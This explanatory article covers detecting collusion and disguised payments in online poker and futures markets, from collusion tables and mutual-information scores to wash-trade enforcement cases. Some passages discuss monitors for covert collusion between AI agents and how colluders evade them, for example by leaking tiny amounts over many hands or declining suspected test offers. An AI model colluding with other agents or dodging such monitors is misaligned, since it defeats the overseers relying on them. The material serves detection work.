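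A freeze delays an honest player's access to their money, while confiscation takes it away, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for confiscation. New Jersey's rules reflected this difference. The earlier version required a site's gaming manager to notify the regulator immediately about anyone "reasonably suspected" of collusion or money laundering. A later provision of the New Jersey Administrative Code allows an operator to confiscate funds only on listed grounds, which include a court order, a confirmed chargeback (a card payment that the bank has reversed) and a finding that the player engaged in collusion or chip dumping. Operators must also file a monthly report of the total they have removed.

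Once the real cardholder complains, the bank may reverse the thief's $1,000 deposit into the Crow account. The reversal would be grounds for taking $1,000 from Crow, but that account is empty. To take the money from Finch, the site needs a different ground, such as chip dumping, so it has to show what happened at the table.

Sites don't always act in time. The Gambling Commission criticized one gambling operator for an avoidable delay in investigating accounts that someone other than the registered holder might have funded or controlled.

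Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Sumsub says operators usually respond to soft play with warnings, whereas chip dumping with unexplained money should lead to a financial crime review. Under British guidance, sites that close an account after an investigation should keep a file with the players' details, the sums, the reason for the investigation and evidence such as chat logs. The guidance does not specify how one-sided the losses must be or how many bad hands are enough, so operators have to judge this themselves and can get it wrong.

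An admission can settle a case when the hand records are inconclusive. Sumsub mentions a player who admitted in 2011 to using chip dumping to transfer about $100,000 to another player on the site Lock Poker.

### Making it harder to lose to a partner

Random seating prevents partners from choosing the same table. If 300 players are waiting for tables of six, the chance that a particular partner lands at Crow's table is 5 in 299, or 1.7%. If only 12 players are waiting at four in the morning, it rises to 5 in 11, or 45%, so partners may still meet by playing at quiet times. New Jersey requires sites to offer players the option of a randomly chosen table. This protects players who want to face strangers, but colluders can decline it.

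Anonymous tables hide players' usernames, which makes regular opponents harder to recognize. Two colluders can still find each other by phone, but honest players can't notice that the same two accounts keep helping each other. PartyPoker accepted a similar drawback when it removed opponents' names from downloadable hand histories, because some customers had used the data to profile weaker players. Pasanen's team considers its own detection good enough to make up for the lost outside scrutiny.

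Nevada allows a player only one account with each operator and one seat in each game. Until the operator has verified the player's identity, the player cannot deposit more than $5,000 or withdraw anything. If verification takes longer than 30 days, the operator must suspend the account, keep the winnings and refund the remaining deposits. This would stop Finch from cashing out under an invented name, but a convincing stolen identity might still pass. Nevada also requires controls to ensure that only humans play, so an AI agent would not be allowed to play even if it never colluded.

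The World Series of Poker has tried to remove one motive for losing on purpose. Under a new rule, players forfeit their prize money if they accept an outside payment based on their result (Card Player, *2026 World Series Of Poker Rule Change Seeks To Eliminate ClubWPT Gold*, 2026). At the 2025 Millionaire Maker, an online poker room had promised the winner a $1 million bonus. The room paid it even though the organizers had withheld the title, according to Card Player (2025). The organizers also banned both finalists.

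### What the sites don't publish

Most poker rooms keep their methods secret. When PartyPoker's interviewer asked about bots, Pasanen gave only the basics, because more detail could help bot operators avoid detection. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often the software is wrong.

Some sites publish totals for the bots (programs that play poker) they catch. PartyPoker closed 277 bot accounts and returned $735,000 to players (Payment Expert, 2019). In 2023, 888poker closed 161 accounts and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers, an average of $89 each (Pilkington, 2024, *Latest Gambling News*). These totals do not include the accounts the sites missed or the honest players they flagged. They are also a poor measure of chip dumping, because two people can dump chips without any software.

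Players sometimes find bots that a site has missed. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a customer who identified more than 130 suspected bot accounts over four months and repeatedly sent evidence to the site, which eventually banned many of them. He could do this because bots play against strangers. Crow and Finch play only each other, so no customer would have a record of their hands.

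### A detector for rival teams that don't fight

Academic researchers have published work on detecting collusion in card games, auctions and video games. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses data from an online game in which 20 small teams fight until one is left. Several of the researchers worked for the game company Electronic Arts. Some rival teams avoided each other and attacked everyone else so that they could finish first and second. This is soft play rather than a transfer, but a poker site also has to find a few colluding pairs among a huge number of honest ones.

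The game's designers had confirmed fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a program on labeled examples, so Greige and colleagues looked for unusual pairs of opponents. For each pair, they measured how close together the two players landed at the start of a match and how many places apart their teams finished. They also counted the matches the two had shared, including consecutive ones, and checked whether the pair had played as teammates.

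The first dataset covered 113,060 matches over three days. On average, opponents landed about 31,400 distance units apart and their teams finished about five places apart. The most suspicious pair landed only 1,971 units apart and finished an average of 1.18 places apart over 11 matches.

Greige and colleagues also calculated how likely such results would be by luck. If every finishing order is equally likely, two given teams finish next to each other in the top ten with a probability of 18/380, or 4.7%. The chance that they do so in exactly three of five matches is

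10 × 0.047³ × 0.953² ≈ 0.00094,

or about 1 in 1,060. But among 100,000 honest pairs who had each met five times, about 94 would still do it by luck. The real number would probably be higher, because two strong teams will often both survive until late in the match.

Greige and colleagues combined the measurements with a method called Isolation Forest. It picks one measurement at random, such as landing distance, and splits the pairs into two groups at a random value. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every pair is alone. An ordinary pair usually takes many splits to isolate because many other pairs have similar measurements, while a pair with 11 shared matches and a tiny landing distance may take only a few.

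The program repeats this with 100 random trees, each built from a sample of 1,000 pairs. In the standard version of the method, a pair's score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 13 here. A typical pair scores around 0.5, and one that takes only six or seven splits scores about 0.7. Greige and colleagues use a different scale, where negative scores mark outliers.

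The detector flagged 288 pairs in the first dataset and 56 in the second. The designers judged that 14 of the 20 most unusual pairs in the first were probably colluding, and confirmed 16 of the top 20 in the second. Checking a clear case took them about three minutes. At that speed, reviewing the 288 flagged pairs would take a little over 14 hours, while reviewing all 347,890 pairs of opponents in the first dataset would take more than 17,000 hours.

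That is a useful screen, but the hit rates are less reliable than they look. The designers judged whether pairs were colluding mainly by consecutive matches and repeated close finishes, which the detector had also used, so some agreement was inevitable. Two of the top five pairs in the first dataset also probably came from the same two teams and so aren't separate cases, since each pair shared 18 matches and had the same average gap of 3.44 places. The designers could not confirm that either pair was colluding. The results also don't show how many colluders the detector missed.

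Isolation Forest flags anything rare, whether or not it looks like collusion. In the second dataset, it also flagged pairs whose teams finished more than 14 places apart on average. Greige and colleagues did not consider these pairs suspicious, because colluding teams in this game try to finish close together. One team may have been much weaker, but a team that repeatedly let a partner eliminate it early could produce the same gap, and some of these pairs had landed fairly close to each other. To distinguish a weak team from one that lost on purpose, an investigator would need to know who eliminated whom and whether the losing team had fought back.

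## Telling a deliberate loss from a bad play

A bad poker player and one who loses on purpose can both lose $300 in a night. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know how much each decision cost, who gained from it, and whether the player gave away as much to other opponents.

### Putting a price on a decision

A *value function* estimates how much a player can expect to win from a given point in a game. One way to build it is to choose a reference strategy (a complete set of rules for playing) and calculate what each player would win on average if everyone followed it from that point on. The calculation can include the hidden cards because the site logs them.

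Ana's fold illustrates this. She and Ben have each put $100 into the pot, Ben's hand is worthless, and Ana's kings would win. Suppose the reference strategy would not bet with Ben's hand and would call a bet with Ana's.

| Point in the hand | Ana's expected result | Ben's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| All cards dealt, no bet yet | +$100 | −$100 |
| After Ben's bet | +$200 | −$200 |
| After Ana's fold | −$100 | +$100 |

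By this measure, Ben's bluff was a mistake that gave Ana $100, and her fold then gave him $300. But if the reference strategy would also have folded the kings, the values would have changed to −$100 for Ana and +$100 for Ben as soon as he bet, and her fold would have cost nothing. The method therefore measures departures from the reference strategy, so a player who follows that strategy exactly can lose a lot of money without the method counting any of it as given away.

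One expensive fold still proves little, because timid players fold winning hands too, but they also fold losing ones. Suppose Ben bluffs on one bet in four and has the better hand on the other three. Compared with calling, folding to all four bets loses Ana $300 on the bluff and saves her $100 on each of the others, so her folds cost nothing overall. But if Ben tells her over the phone when he is bluffing, and she folds only then, every fold costs her $300.

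### The collusion table

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, used value functions to look for colluding pairs. For each hand, they build a *collusion table*, which shows how much each player's actions helped or harmed every player. The effect of player *k* on player *j* is

*C*(*j*, *k*) = Σ [*V*ⱼ(after the action) − *V*ⱼ(before the action)],

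where *V*ⱼ is the value function for player *j* and the sum covers every action that *k* took in the hand. The cards get a column of their own, which records how much each deal changed the players' prospects.

Their example has three players. The paper prints C's effect on A as +2, but the table below uses +1. C's column must add up to zero because one player's gain is another's loss, and it does so only with +1. The row total and the published scores also require +1.

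| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Effect of the cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| On B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| On C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A and B together lost 30, so a search for suspicious winners would miss them. But C won only because the cards were worth 45 to C. With their actions, A and B each helped the other and harmed C.

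### Two ways to score a pair

Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores from this table. *Total impact* adds up everything that the two players' actions did for the two of them:

*C*(A, A) + *C*(A, B) + *C*(B, A) + *C*(B, B) = −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12.

Since each player's column adds up to zero, this is also the amount that A's and B's actions took from everyone else. Here, A's actions took 5 from C and B's took 7.

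*Marginal impact* measures whether each player treated the other better than the rest of the table. It takes A's effect on B, subtracts A's average effect on the outsiders, and then does the same for B. With C as the only outsider, the score is

[8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = 13 + 20 = +33.

The pair A and C scores −10 on total impact and −14 on marginal impact, while the pair B and C scores −14 and −19. A and B are therefore the suspicious pair on both measures.

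The scores differ when one player simply pays another. In the examples below, B and C do nothing unusual, so only A's actions count.

| What A does | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Total impact of A and B | Marginal impact of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands 50 to B | −50 | +50 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Loses 50 to the table through bad play | −50 | +25 | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| Helps B win 50 from C | 0 | +50 | −50 | +50 | +100 |

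Total impact does not detect the payment because the pair is no richer overall. On a site that charges a fee, the score would be slightly negative. Marginal impact detects the payment and does not flag the bad player, who lost equally to B and C.

Neither score would have detected the thief's transfer of $1,000 from Crow to Finch at a two-player table. Total impact is always zero in a two-player game without fees, and marginal impact needs at least one player outside the pair for comparison.

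### Fourteen agents and 364 million hands

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable set of human games with known colluders, so they created their own using poker programs. The programs played a short form of three-player Texas Hold'em with two betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. Their strategies came from counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays against itself repeatedly and gradually shifts toward the actions that would have earned more.

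To create partners, the researchers set each program to maximize its own winnings plus 0.9 times the other's. The paper reports that this gave the partners an advantage against an honest opponent of 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet used as a unit). If the big blind is $10, that is 53 cents a hand. The thesis behind the paper, Mazrooei (2012), *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, lists 53 for a weight of 0.99 and 59 for a weight of 0.9, so one of the two works probably has an error, though the difference is small.

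The seven kinds of agent each had a strong and a weak version. Two were partners who colluded when they met and otherwise played normally. One always played normally, one switched to a defensive strategy whenever both partners were at the table, and one always played defensively. The other two represented poor players who help others by accident, and always favored the player on their right or left, whoever it was.

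Each of the 364 possible trios of the fourteen agents played a million hands, and there were 91 pairs to rank. The strong partners won more than any other agents. The weak partners lost about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand over all their games, slightly less than the 15 that the weak honest agent lost. Their overall results would therefore not have attracted attention.

Mazrooei and colleagues scored all 91 pairs with two reference strategies. One was a version of the strong honest agent's strategy. The other was of medium quality and did not match any agent's in the field. The table gives each pair's rank, with its score in brackets, measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

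| Pair | Total impact, strong reference | Marginal impact, strong reference | Total impact, medium reference | Marginal impact, medium reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partners | 1st (101) | 2nd (109) | 1st (89) | 2nd (111) |
| Weak partners | 2nd (39) | 3rd (45) | 4th (31) | 3rd (42) |
| Weak and strong agents that favor the right | 3rd (38) | 1st (120) | 3rd (35) | 1st (124) |
| Strong agents that favor the left and the right | 4th (35) | 4th (22) | 2nd (37) | 4th (35) |
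| Fifth-ranked pair | 9 | 5 | 13 | 14 |

Both real partnerships ranked in the top four every time, usually well ahead of the fifth-ranked pair. The margin of error was about 15 either way, so the order of the three pairs with total-impact scores between 31 and 39 means little. An investigator who checked the top four of the 91 pairs would still have found both partnerships.

### Unintentional colluders

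The other two pairs in the top four had no arrangement. The two agents that favor the player on their right outranked the strong partners on marginal impact. Only one of them can sit on the other's right at a three-seat table, so at most one could have been helping the other in any hand.

The table correctly showed that these agents gave one player an advantage over another, but it doesn't show why they played that way. Mazrooei and colleagues accept this and say that a human expert might have to clear such pairs. Slany and Kienreich, whose own prisoner's dilemma program benefited from two losing entrants they had never met, went further. They concluded that nobody can accuse a strategy of collusion if the moves that triggered the other player's losses are reasonable for someone trying to win.

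In this experiment, an investigator could have told the real partners from the accidental helpers by checking whether the help went to a particular player or a particular seat. The real partners played normally when the other was absent. The accidental helpers favored whoever sat in a certain seat, so changing the seats would have changed who benefited. Human habits are less consistent, but a site could still check whether a player who is generous to one account is equally generous to others in the same position.

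### Why the direct measure of payment failed

Mazrooei's thesis also tests a score called mutual impact, which adds A's effect on B to B's effect on A. In the three-player example, the score is 8 + 13 = 21. It seems like the natural measure of a payment because it counts only what the two players gave each other.

Mutual impact performed badly, ranking the strong partners 9th and the weak partners 17th. Seven of the eight pairs ranked above the strong partners included the same agent, the weak one that favors the player on its right. This agent had the worst results in the field, losing 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Mutual impact counted losses from bad play as help to a partner, so the agent scored highly with almost everyone it met. Marginal impact reduces this problem by subtracting what the player gave to outsiders.

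The partners also had no reason to pay each other. Each valued the other's winnings at 0.9 of its own, so giving its partner 50 chips counted as a loss of 50 and a gain of 45. A sacrifice was worthwhile only if the partner gained at least 1.11 times what the player gave up, and the difference had to come from the third player. These agents had learned to team up against an outsider, but none had been trained to dump chips. The arithmetic suggests that marginal impact would detect chip dumping, but the experiment did not test this.

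A weight above 1 would make a pure transfer worthwhile. At exactly 1, partners would not care which of them won the pot once everyone else had folded, so they would act at random. Mazrooei kept the weight below 1 to avoid this. A researcher testing for payments could instead reward one agent only for the other's winnings, which is closer to the thief's position with Crow and Finch.

### When the reference strategy is wrong

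The method depends on a reasonable estimate of honest play. Mazrooei's thesis first tried a simple reference strategy in which everyone calls every bet until the end. In a test with the two strong partners and an honest third player, the pair made up of one partner and the honest player scored 456 on total impact, higher than the real partnership's 401.

Real players fold and raise often, so nearly everything they did was a large departure from a reference that always calls. When three identical honest agents played each other, this reference produced entries as large as 572 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than ten times the partners' advantage. With a reference closer to the agents' actual play, no entry in a comparable test was larger than about 1.5 thousandths.

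The scores also miss unskilled colluders. The thesis included an even weaker set of agents, which could only tell good cards from bad ones. When partners from this set played together, they lost a combined 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and none of the scores identified them. A site would still want to know about a failed attempt to cheat, even though it may do little harm.

In a market, the fair price can take the place of the reference strategy. When hundreds of other people are trading at $50, an investigator can easily calculate the loss from buying at $51. In the thinly traded products that Marcus chose, the investigator may not know whether the fair price was $50 or $51, and so can't tell whether the trade was a payment or a normal purchase.

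### How many hands it takes

Luck can hide a small payment for a very long time. Suppose one player leaks an average of δ big blinds per hand to another, and the results of single hands have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how widely they vary. The average over *n* hands then has a standard error of σ/√*n*. For the leak to equal *z* standard errors, the investigator needs

*n* = (*z*σ/δ)².

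With an assumed σ of 9 big blinds, a leak of 0.1 and *z* = 3, this gives (3 × 9/0.1)² = 72,900 hands. At 75 hands an hour, the two players would have to share a table for 972 hours. Even then, the leak would pass the threshold only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push the measured average down as up. Catching it about five times in six takes 129,600 hands. An honest pair would pass the same threshold by luck about once in 740 tests, so a site that checks many pairs should expect to flag some honest ones.

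Patient colluders can also pass more between them before they reach the threshold. Halving the leak per hand quadruples the number of hands it takes to get there, so the total doubles.

| Leak per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed | Total moved by then (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 729 |
| 0.1 | 72,900 | 7,290 |
| 0.05 | 291,600 | 14,580 |

Two people are unlikely to play 291,600 hands together to settle a debt, but two programs could do it much more easily because they can play at many tables at once and don't need to sleep. A thief who wants to withdraw the money today doesn't have time for that many hands and must lose large pots, which show up quickly.

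Investigators can reduce the number of hands they need by taking luck out of the results. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100 in the pot, one card is still to come and Ana will win four times in five. The value of her position is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = +$60. A good card raises it by $40 and a bad card lowers it by $160, so the average change is 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $160 = 0. If the value function has this property at every deal, subtracting these changes from the results removes some of the variation without changing the long-run average.

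The saving can be large because σ is squared in the formula. If the calculation cuts σ from 9 to 4.5, the number of hands needed falls from 72,900 to 18,225, and if it cuts σ to 3, the number falls to 8,100. Collusion tables already have this benefit because both scores ignore the column for the cards. But in the thesis, Mazrooei sampled one deal at a time instead of averaging over all possible deals, which saved computing time but added back some of the noise.

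Bet sizes also affect how many hands it takes to detect a leak. The game in the thesis limited bets, so players' results had standard deviations of only about 2.4 to 4.0 big blinds per hand. With σ = 4, detecting a leak of 0.1 big blinds per hand takes 14,400 hands. Results usually vary more in games without such limits.

Mazrooei and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 hands per trio, using the medium-quality reference. The strong partners again ranked first on total impact, and the weak partners fourth. On marginal impact, the strong partners ranked first and the weak partners third, while the agents that favor the player on their right dropped to second. That pair's score fell from 124 to 39, so the exact numbers are not very reliable at this sample size.

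Each ranking still used 1.2 million hands per pair, since every pair appeared in 12 trios. Mazrooei and colleagues note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At 400,000 a year, two professionals would have to play at the same tables for three years to produce as much evidence.

### Checking whether actions move together

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed a method that needs no reference strategy. They measure the *mutual information* between two players' actions, which is how much knowing one player's action helps to predict the other's. The standard formula is

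*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of rounds in which one player chose *x* and the other chose *y*, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares for each player separately. If the players choose independently, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) times *p*(*y*), every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Ana chooses each move a third of the time. If Ben always makes the same move as Ana, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If he matches her in half the rounds and chooses at random in the rest, their mutual information is one third of a bit. Bonjour and colleagues found that mutual information could detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They then extended the method to poker, where players take turns and cannot see each other's cards, and reported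 that it worked there too.

The measure doesn't show who gains, though, which is a serious weakness when looking for payments. The mutual information is 1.58 bits whether Ben always plays the move that beats Ana's, always plays the move that loses to hers, or always ties with her.

The mutual information between two agents' moves can be exactly zero even when one is steadily giving points to the other. Between checks, Slany and Kienreich's Hitman and Godfather never change their moves, so knowing one agent's move does not improve a prediction of the other's, while the Hitman gives up every point it could have earned.

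Honest players can score well above zero. In poker, a large raise makes everyone else more likely to fold, so the players' actions are related without any agreement. Two trading agents that react to the same news will often buy at the same time, and two copies of the same language model may make similar choices because they received similar instructions. An investigator can reduce the problem by comparing only rounds in which both players had the same public information, but this leaves fewer rounds. Short records also inflate the score. Over 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, two independent random players would average about 0.06 bits.

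Mutual information is therefore more useful for finding pairs of players worth checking in a game that nobody knows how to play well. If a value function is available, a collusion table can then show which player in a pair gained.

### Later work

Both approaches predate today's AI agents, and recent work on language models often uses other evidence. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, lists Bonjour and colleagues' method alongside detectors that read agents' messages or their internal activity. Denamganaï warns that all of these signals can appear when no partner is acting on them, so detectors that rely on them may flag innocent exchanges. Denamganaï instead proposes comparing how a partner and an outsider react to the same message, much as marginal impact compares how a player treats a partner and an outsider.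 *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) also scores pairs of agents, but it uses the models' internals rather than what the agents win or lose.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) also measures each participant's effect on others, drawing on the VCG principle from auction theory, under which bidders pay for the loss their presence causes others. Used alone, its measures generally needed groups of about 50 colluders for near-perfect detection. Combining the measures lowered that number to about 20. These results are encouraging for detecting large rings, but a payment between agents may involve only two of them.

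*Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) takes a more active approach than waiting for suspicious plays, and comes closer to testing for a deliberate loss. The platform offers an agent the chance to give up 1 point so that a particular other agent gains 2. An agent that cares only about its own score should decline, but one that shares winnings with the other agent should accept, because together they come out 1 point ahead.

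This offer would also have worked on Mazrooei's partners. They had no reason to hand over chips one for one, but they would have valued the 2 points at 1.8, more than the 1 point they would lose by accepting. A bad poker player can lose a large pot because the right play is hard to find, but anyone who understands this offer can see that accepting it loses them a point.

The platform can test several pairs at once. Suppose agents 1 and 4 are partners, and so are agents 2 and 3. In the first round, the platform offers each agent the chance to sacrifice a point for any agent with a lower number, and it observes only whether the agent accepts at least one offer. Agents 3 and 4 accept. In the next round, both can sacrifice only for agent 1. Agent 4 accepts, so its partner is agent 1. Agent 3 declines, so its partner must be agent 2, the only other agent with a lower number.

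Each further round halves every agent's list of possible partners. Xu and colleagues prove that log₂ *n* + 2 rounds are enough for *n* agents, or 12 rounds for 1,024 agents. A platform that can run only auctions needs more rounds. Their formula gives 34 for 1,024 bidders when no group is larger than two.

The proof assumes that partners share their rewards and always choose what is best for the group, and that the platform can see which agents want to depart from its suggested move. Real agents may misread the offer or accept it because they tend to be helpful, as the accidental helpers did in poker. Colluders who suspect the offer is a test can decline it and give up only the 1 point they would have gained together.

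## How exchanges detect wash trades and money passes

A futures exchange can usually work out the cost of a suspicious trade from the market price, but it has a harder time showing that the buyer and seller arranged the trade. The rules differ on how much the exchange has to show.

### What the rules forbid

Section 4c(a) of the U.S. Commodity Exchange Act bans wash sales, fictitious sales and "accommodation trades", in which one trader takes the other side of an improper deal as a favor. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited transactions*, also bans trades that put a false price on record. These provisions do not define the terms or mention intent, so much of the detail comes from the exchanges' own rules.

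CME Group bans wash trades under Rule 534, which it explains in *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2020). Nobody may place buy and sell orders in the same contract if they know, or reasonably should know, that the purpose is to avoid taking a genuine position exposed to market risk. The rule also covers orders for accounts with a common owner if the trader intends to remove market risk or price competition.

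A money pass avoids both market risk (the chance that the price moves against someone who holds a position) and price competition (the chance for other people to offer a better price). If A buys from B at $51 after agreeing to sell back at $50, a fall in the market price to $48 in between costs A nothing extra, because B has promised to pay $50. Nobody else gets a real chance to sell to A for less than $51.

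Even so, Rule 534 does not clearly cover money passes, because CME's definition of a wash trade requires the same or a similar price. It is debatable whether $51 and $50 are similar, and the prices become less similar as the payment per contract grows. Rule 432.G avoids this problem by making it an offense to prearrange trades to move money between accounts. It does not mention who owns the accounts or how close the prices are. According to CME Group's *Illegal Money Passing Between Accounts* (2011), the exchange reviews paired purchases and sales between the same parties if they look prearranged for this purpose.

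The federal regulation *Compliance With Rules* (eCFR, 2012) requires every licensed US futures exchange (a "designated contract market") to prohibit wash trading and money passes. This includes prediction markets that hold the license.

European law uses the term "wash trade" for both wash trades and money passes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2021) applies it to arrangements in which neither ownership nor market risk changes hands, and to those in which either passes between parties "acting in concert or collusion". Two cooperating parties can therefore commit a wash trade in Europe without having a common owner. The regulation also lists warning signs, such as a small group of parties repeating a transaction unusually often.

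### Two money passes, trade by trade

In May 2021, Yueyu Bao opened a futures account that he later used to receive money from a cousin in California. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) describes one of their transfers, which they made on November 1, 2021, using wheat futures for delivery in July 2024.

| Chicago time | Order | Result |
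|---|---|---|
| 12:40:41 a.m. | Bao offers to sell 15 contracts at $7.2875 a bushel | The order waits |
| 12:41:12 a.m. | The cousin bids $7.29 for 10 contracts | She buys 10 from Bao at $7.2875 |
| 12:41:50 a.m. | Bao bids $7.1625 for 10 contracts | The order waits |
| 12:42:43 a.m. | The cousin offers 10 contracts at $7.16 | She sells 10 to Bao at $7.1625 |

Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so in about two minutes the cousin lost

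10 × 5,000 × ($7.2875 − $7.1625) = $6,250.

This worked because Bao chose a contract that hardly anyone was trading, for wheat to be delivered more than two and a half years later. An exchange matches a new order with the best price available, so if a stranger had been offering wheat at $7.25, the cousin would have bought from the stranger instead. Bao needed a contract in which everyone else's best bid and best offer were far enough apart for both of his prices to fit between them. In a busy contract, where the best bid and offer might be a quarter of a cent apart, the same two trades would have transferred about $125.

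The hour is weaker evidence than it looks. Half past midnight in Chicago is early afternoon in Shanghai, where the complaint says Bao lives.

Bao and his cousin made 33 fictitious sales of 410 contracts in October and November 2021, messaging or speaking to each other as they traded. The complaint put the total at $159,000, but the court ordered Bao to give up $130,070 and pay a penalty of twice that amount, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Foreign Trader to Pay $390K for Fictitious Sales Scheme* (2024). The CFTC (2023) had already fined the cousin $300,000, more than Bao's penalty, even though she had lost money in every transfer.

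Matthew Marcus moved $390,000 from a law firm's account to his company's through much smaller trades. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* counts 624 round trips among his 1,248 trades. He therefore moved an average of $625 per round trip and made about 89 round trips on each of the seven trading days. Bao received an average of about $3,900 per sale. Bao's trades would be easier to find by searching for large losses, and Marcus's by searching for repeated dealings between two accounts.

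The law firm's owner, a disbarred lawyer, had given Marcus the firm's password and informally allowed him to trade, the CFTC reported. A later order held the lawyer and the firm strictly liable for the trades, whatever their own intentions (CFTC, 2016). Someone who gives an AI agent access to a trading account might face a similar argument, although this case involved a human agent.

### Four clues that mean more together

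Both money passes left the same four clues, and each of them has an innocent explanation.

| Clue | How it helps the payment | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A thinly traded contract | Few strangers can take the other side, and there is room for bad prices | A business needs that product or delivery date |
| Matching orders seconds apart | Strangers have little time to step in | Someone sees an offer and accepts it |
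| Almost always the same counterparty | The money reaches the chosen account | Only one firm is regularly quoting prices |
| The same side keeps losing | The losses are the payment | One side pays the gap between bid and offer every time |

A *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day, can produce all four clues through honest trading. In a thinly traded contract, it may be the only firm quoting prices, so a customer trades with it every time, often within seconds of a new quote. The customer buys at the market maker's higher price and sells at its lower one, and the market maker keeps the difference.

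Investigators therefore can't treat the clues as independent. Suppose each of them appears in one honest pair of accounts out of 20. If the clues were unrelated, all four would appear together in one honest pair out of 160,000. But in a thin market, perhaps half of the honest pairs trade almost exclusively with each other, and a quarter of those show one-way losses because one side always pays the gap. If one in 20 of the remaining pairs also enters matching orders seconds apart, the share with all four clues is

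1/20 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/3,200,

which is 50 times as many false matches.

The order of events can distinguish Bao from a market maker. A market maker usually quotes a buying price and a selling price at the same time, to anyone who wants them. Bao posted an offer, waited for his cousin to take it, and only then posted a bid. His cousin also behaved differently from most customers, who buy a contract to hold it. She sold hers 92 seconds later at a loss of 1.7%, and the pair made such trades repeatedly.

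A faulty trading program could also buy high and sell low until somebody switched it off, but it would lose to whoever offered the best price. If it moved its business to another trader who started quoting better prices, the original winner was probably just lucky. An accident would be much less plausible if the losses stopped whenever the usual counterparty was absent.

### A trader who lost to himself

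Arya Motazedi traded gasoline futures for a large company and also owned or controlled two personal accounts. Between September and November 2013, he prearranged at least 34 trades in which the company bought from those accounts at high prices or sold to them at low ones, according to the CFTC (2015). He also traded ahead of the company's orders at least 12 times. Altogether, his trading cost the company $216,955.80.

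Some of these trades were round trips like Bao's, but in others he dealt with the company only once. Suppose he knew the company was about to buy gasoline at $2.61 a gallon. He could buy from a stranger at $2.60 and sell to the company a moment later, making $420 on a contract of 42,000 gallons. A detector that looks only for two accounts trading back and forth would miss this, because the first trade was with a stranger. The investigator would have to trace where the personal accounts' profits came from.

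CME's disciplinary panel found that Motazedi had violated Rule 432.G and several rules on fraud and the use of private order information, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015). The panel did not cite Rule 534. The two sides of the trades had different owners, and the company had not agreed to lose. Motazedi needed no partner, so there would have been no messages about the next trade to find. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, repaid the loss, and paid fines of $100,000 each to the CFTC and the exchange.

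Part of the winnings can come from traders outside the scheme. Jon Ruggles, a trader for Delta, bought energy futures for accounts in his wife's name and offered to sell them at a price that nobody was yet willing to pay. He then placed a buy order of at least the same size for Delta. De Waal's *Bridging the Week* explains that either Delta bought from his wife's accounts or its order encouraged others to do so. Ruggles made more than $3.5 million from this and similar trades on 71 days in 2012. The CFTC noted that other market participants had filled the rest of his personal orders at the same prices. A test for accounts that trade almost exclusively with one counterparty would therefore have caught only some of his trades.

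### From an alert to a penalty

Bao and his cousin used different brokers. Each broker would normally see only its own customer's orders, but the exchange sees both sides. The exchange also receives identifiers for the people or teams who enter orders. CME Group's *Current Market Regulation Advisory Notices (MRANs)*, a list from 2026, includes guidance on registering those identifiers and on reporting who owns and controls accounts. Ownership records can show that two accounts belong to one person but would not link two cousins, so the exchange also has to look at the trading.

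Outsiders usually can't detect wash trades and money passes by tracing networks of accounts, because they need records that show who traded with whom. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (Fabre and Muni Toke, 2025) notes that centralized trading venues do not provide traders' identities, even in anonymous form.

Under the federal regulations, an exchange's surveillance system must load each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the close. It must be able to flag unusual patterns, compute gains and losses, and reconstruct the sequence of events. The regulations let the exchange choose which patterns to flag. For Bao's wheat trades, a simple alert could flag two accounts that trade the same quantity in both directions within five minutes when one of them loses money. A broad search will also flag many honest trades.

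An analyst then checks the alert. If the exchange has a reasonable basis to suspect a violation, it must open an investigation and normally finish it within 12 months. Staff must write a report even if they find nothing wrong. The regulations also require exchanges to have the authority to obtain whatever information they need, and to make traders accept their jurisdiction before giving them access to the market.

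CME says that brokers who receive simultaneous buy and sell orders must also ask whether the accounts have a common owner. Bao's broker froze the account in November 2021 because of suspicious trading. A year later, in a recorded interview with CME, his cousin admitted that they had traded to pass him money and that he had told her which orders to place and at what prices.

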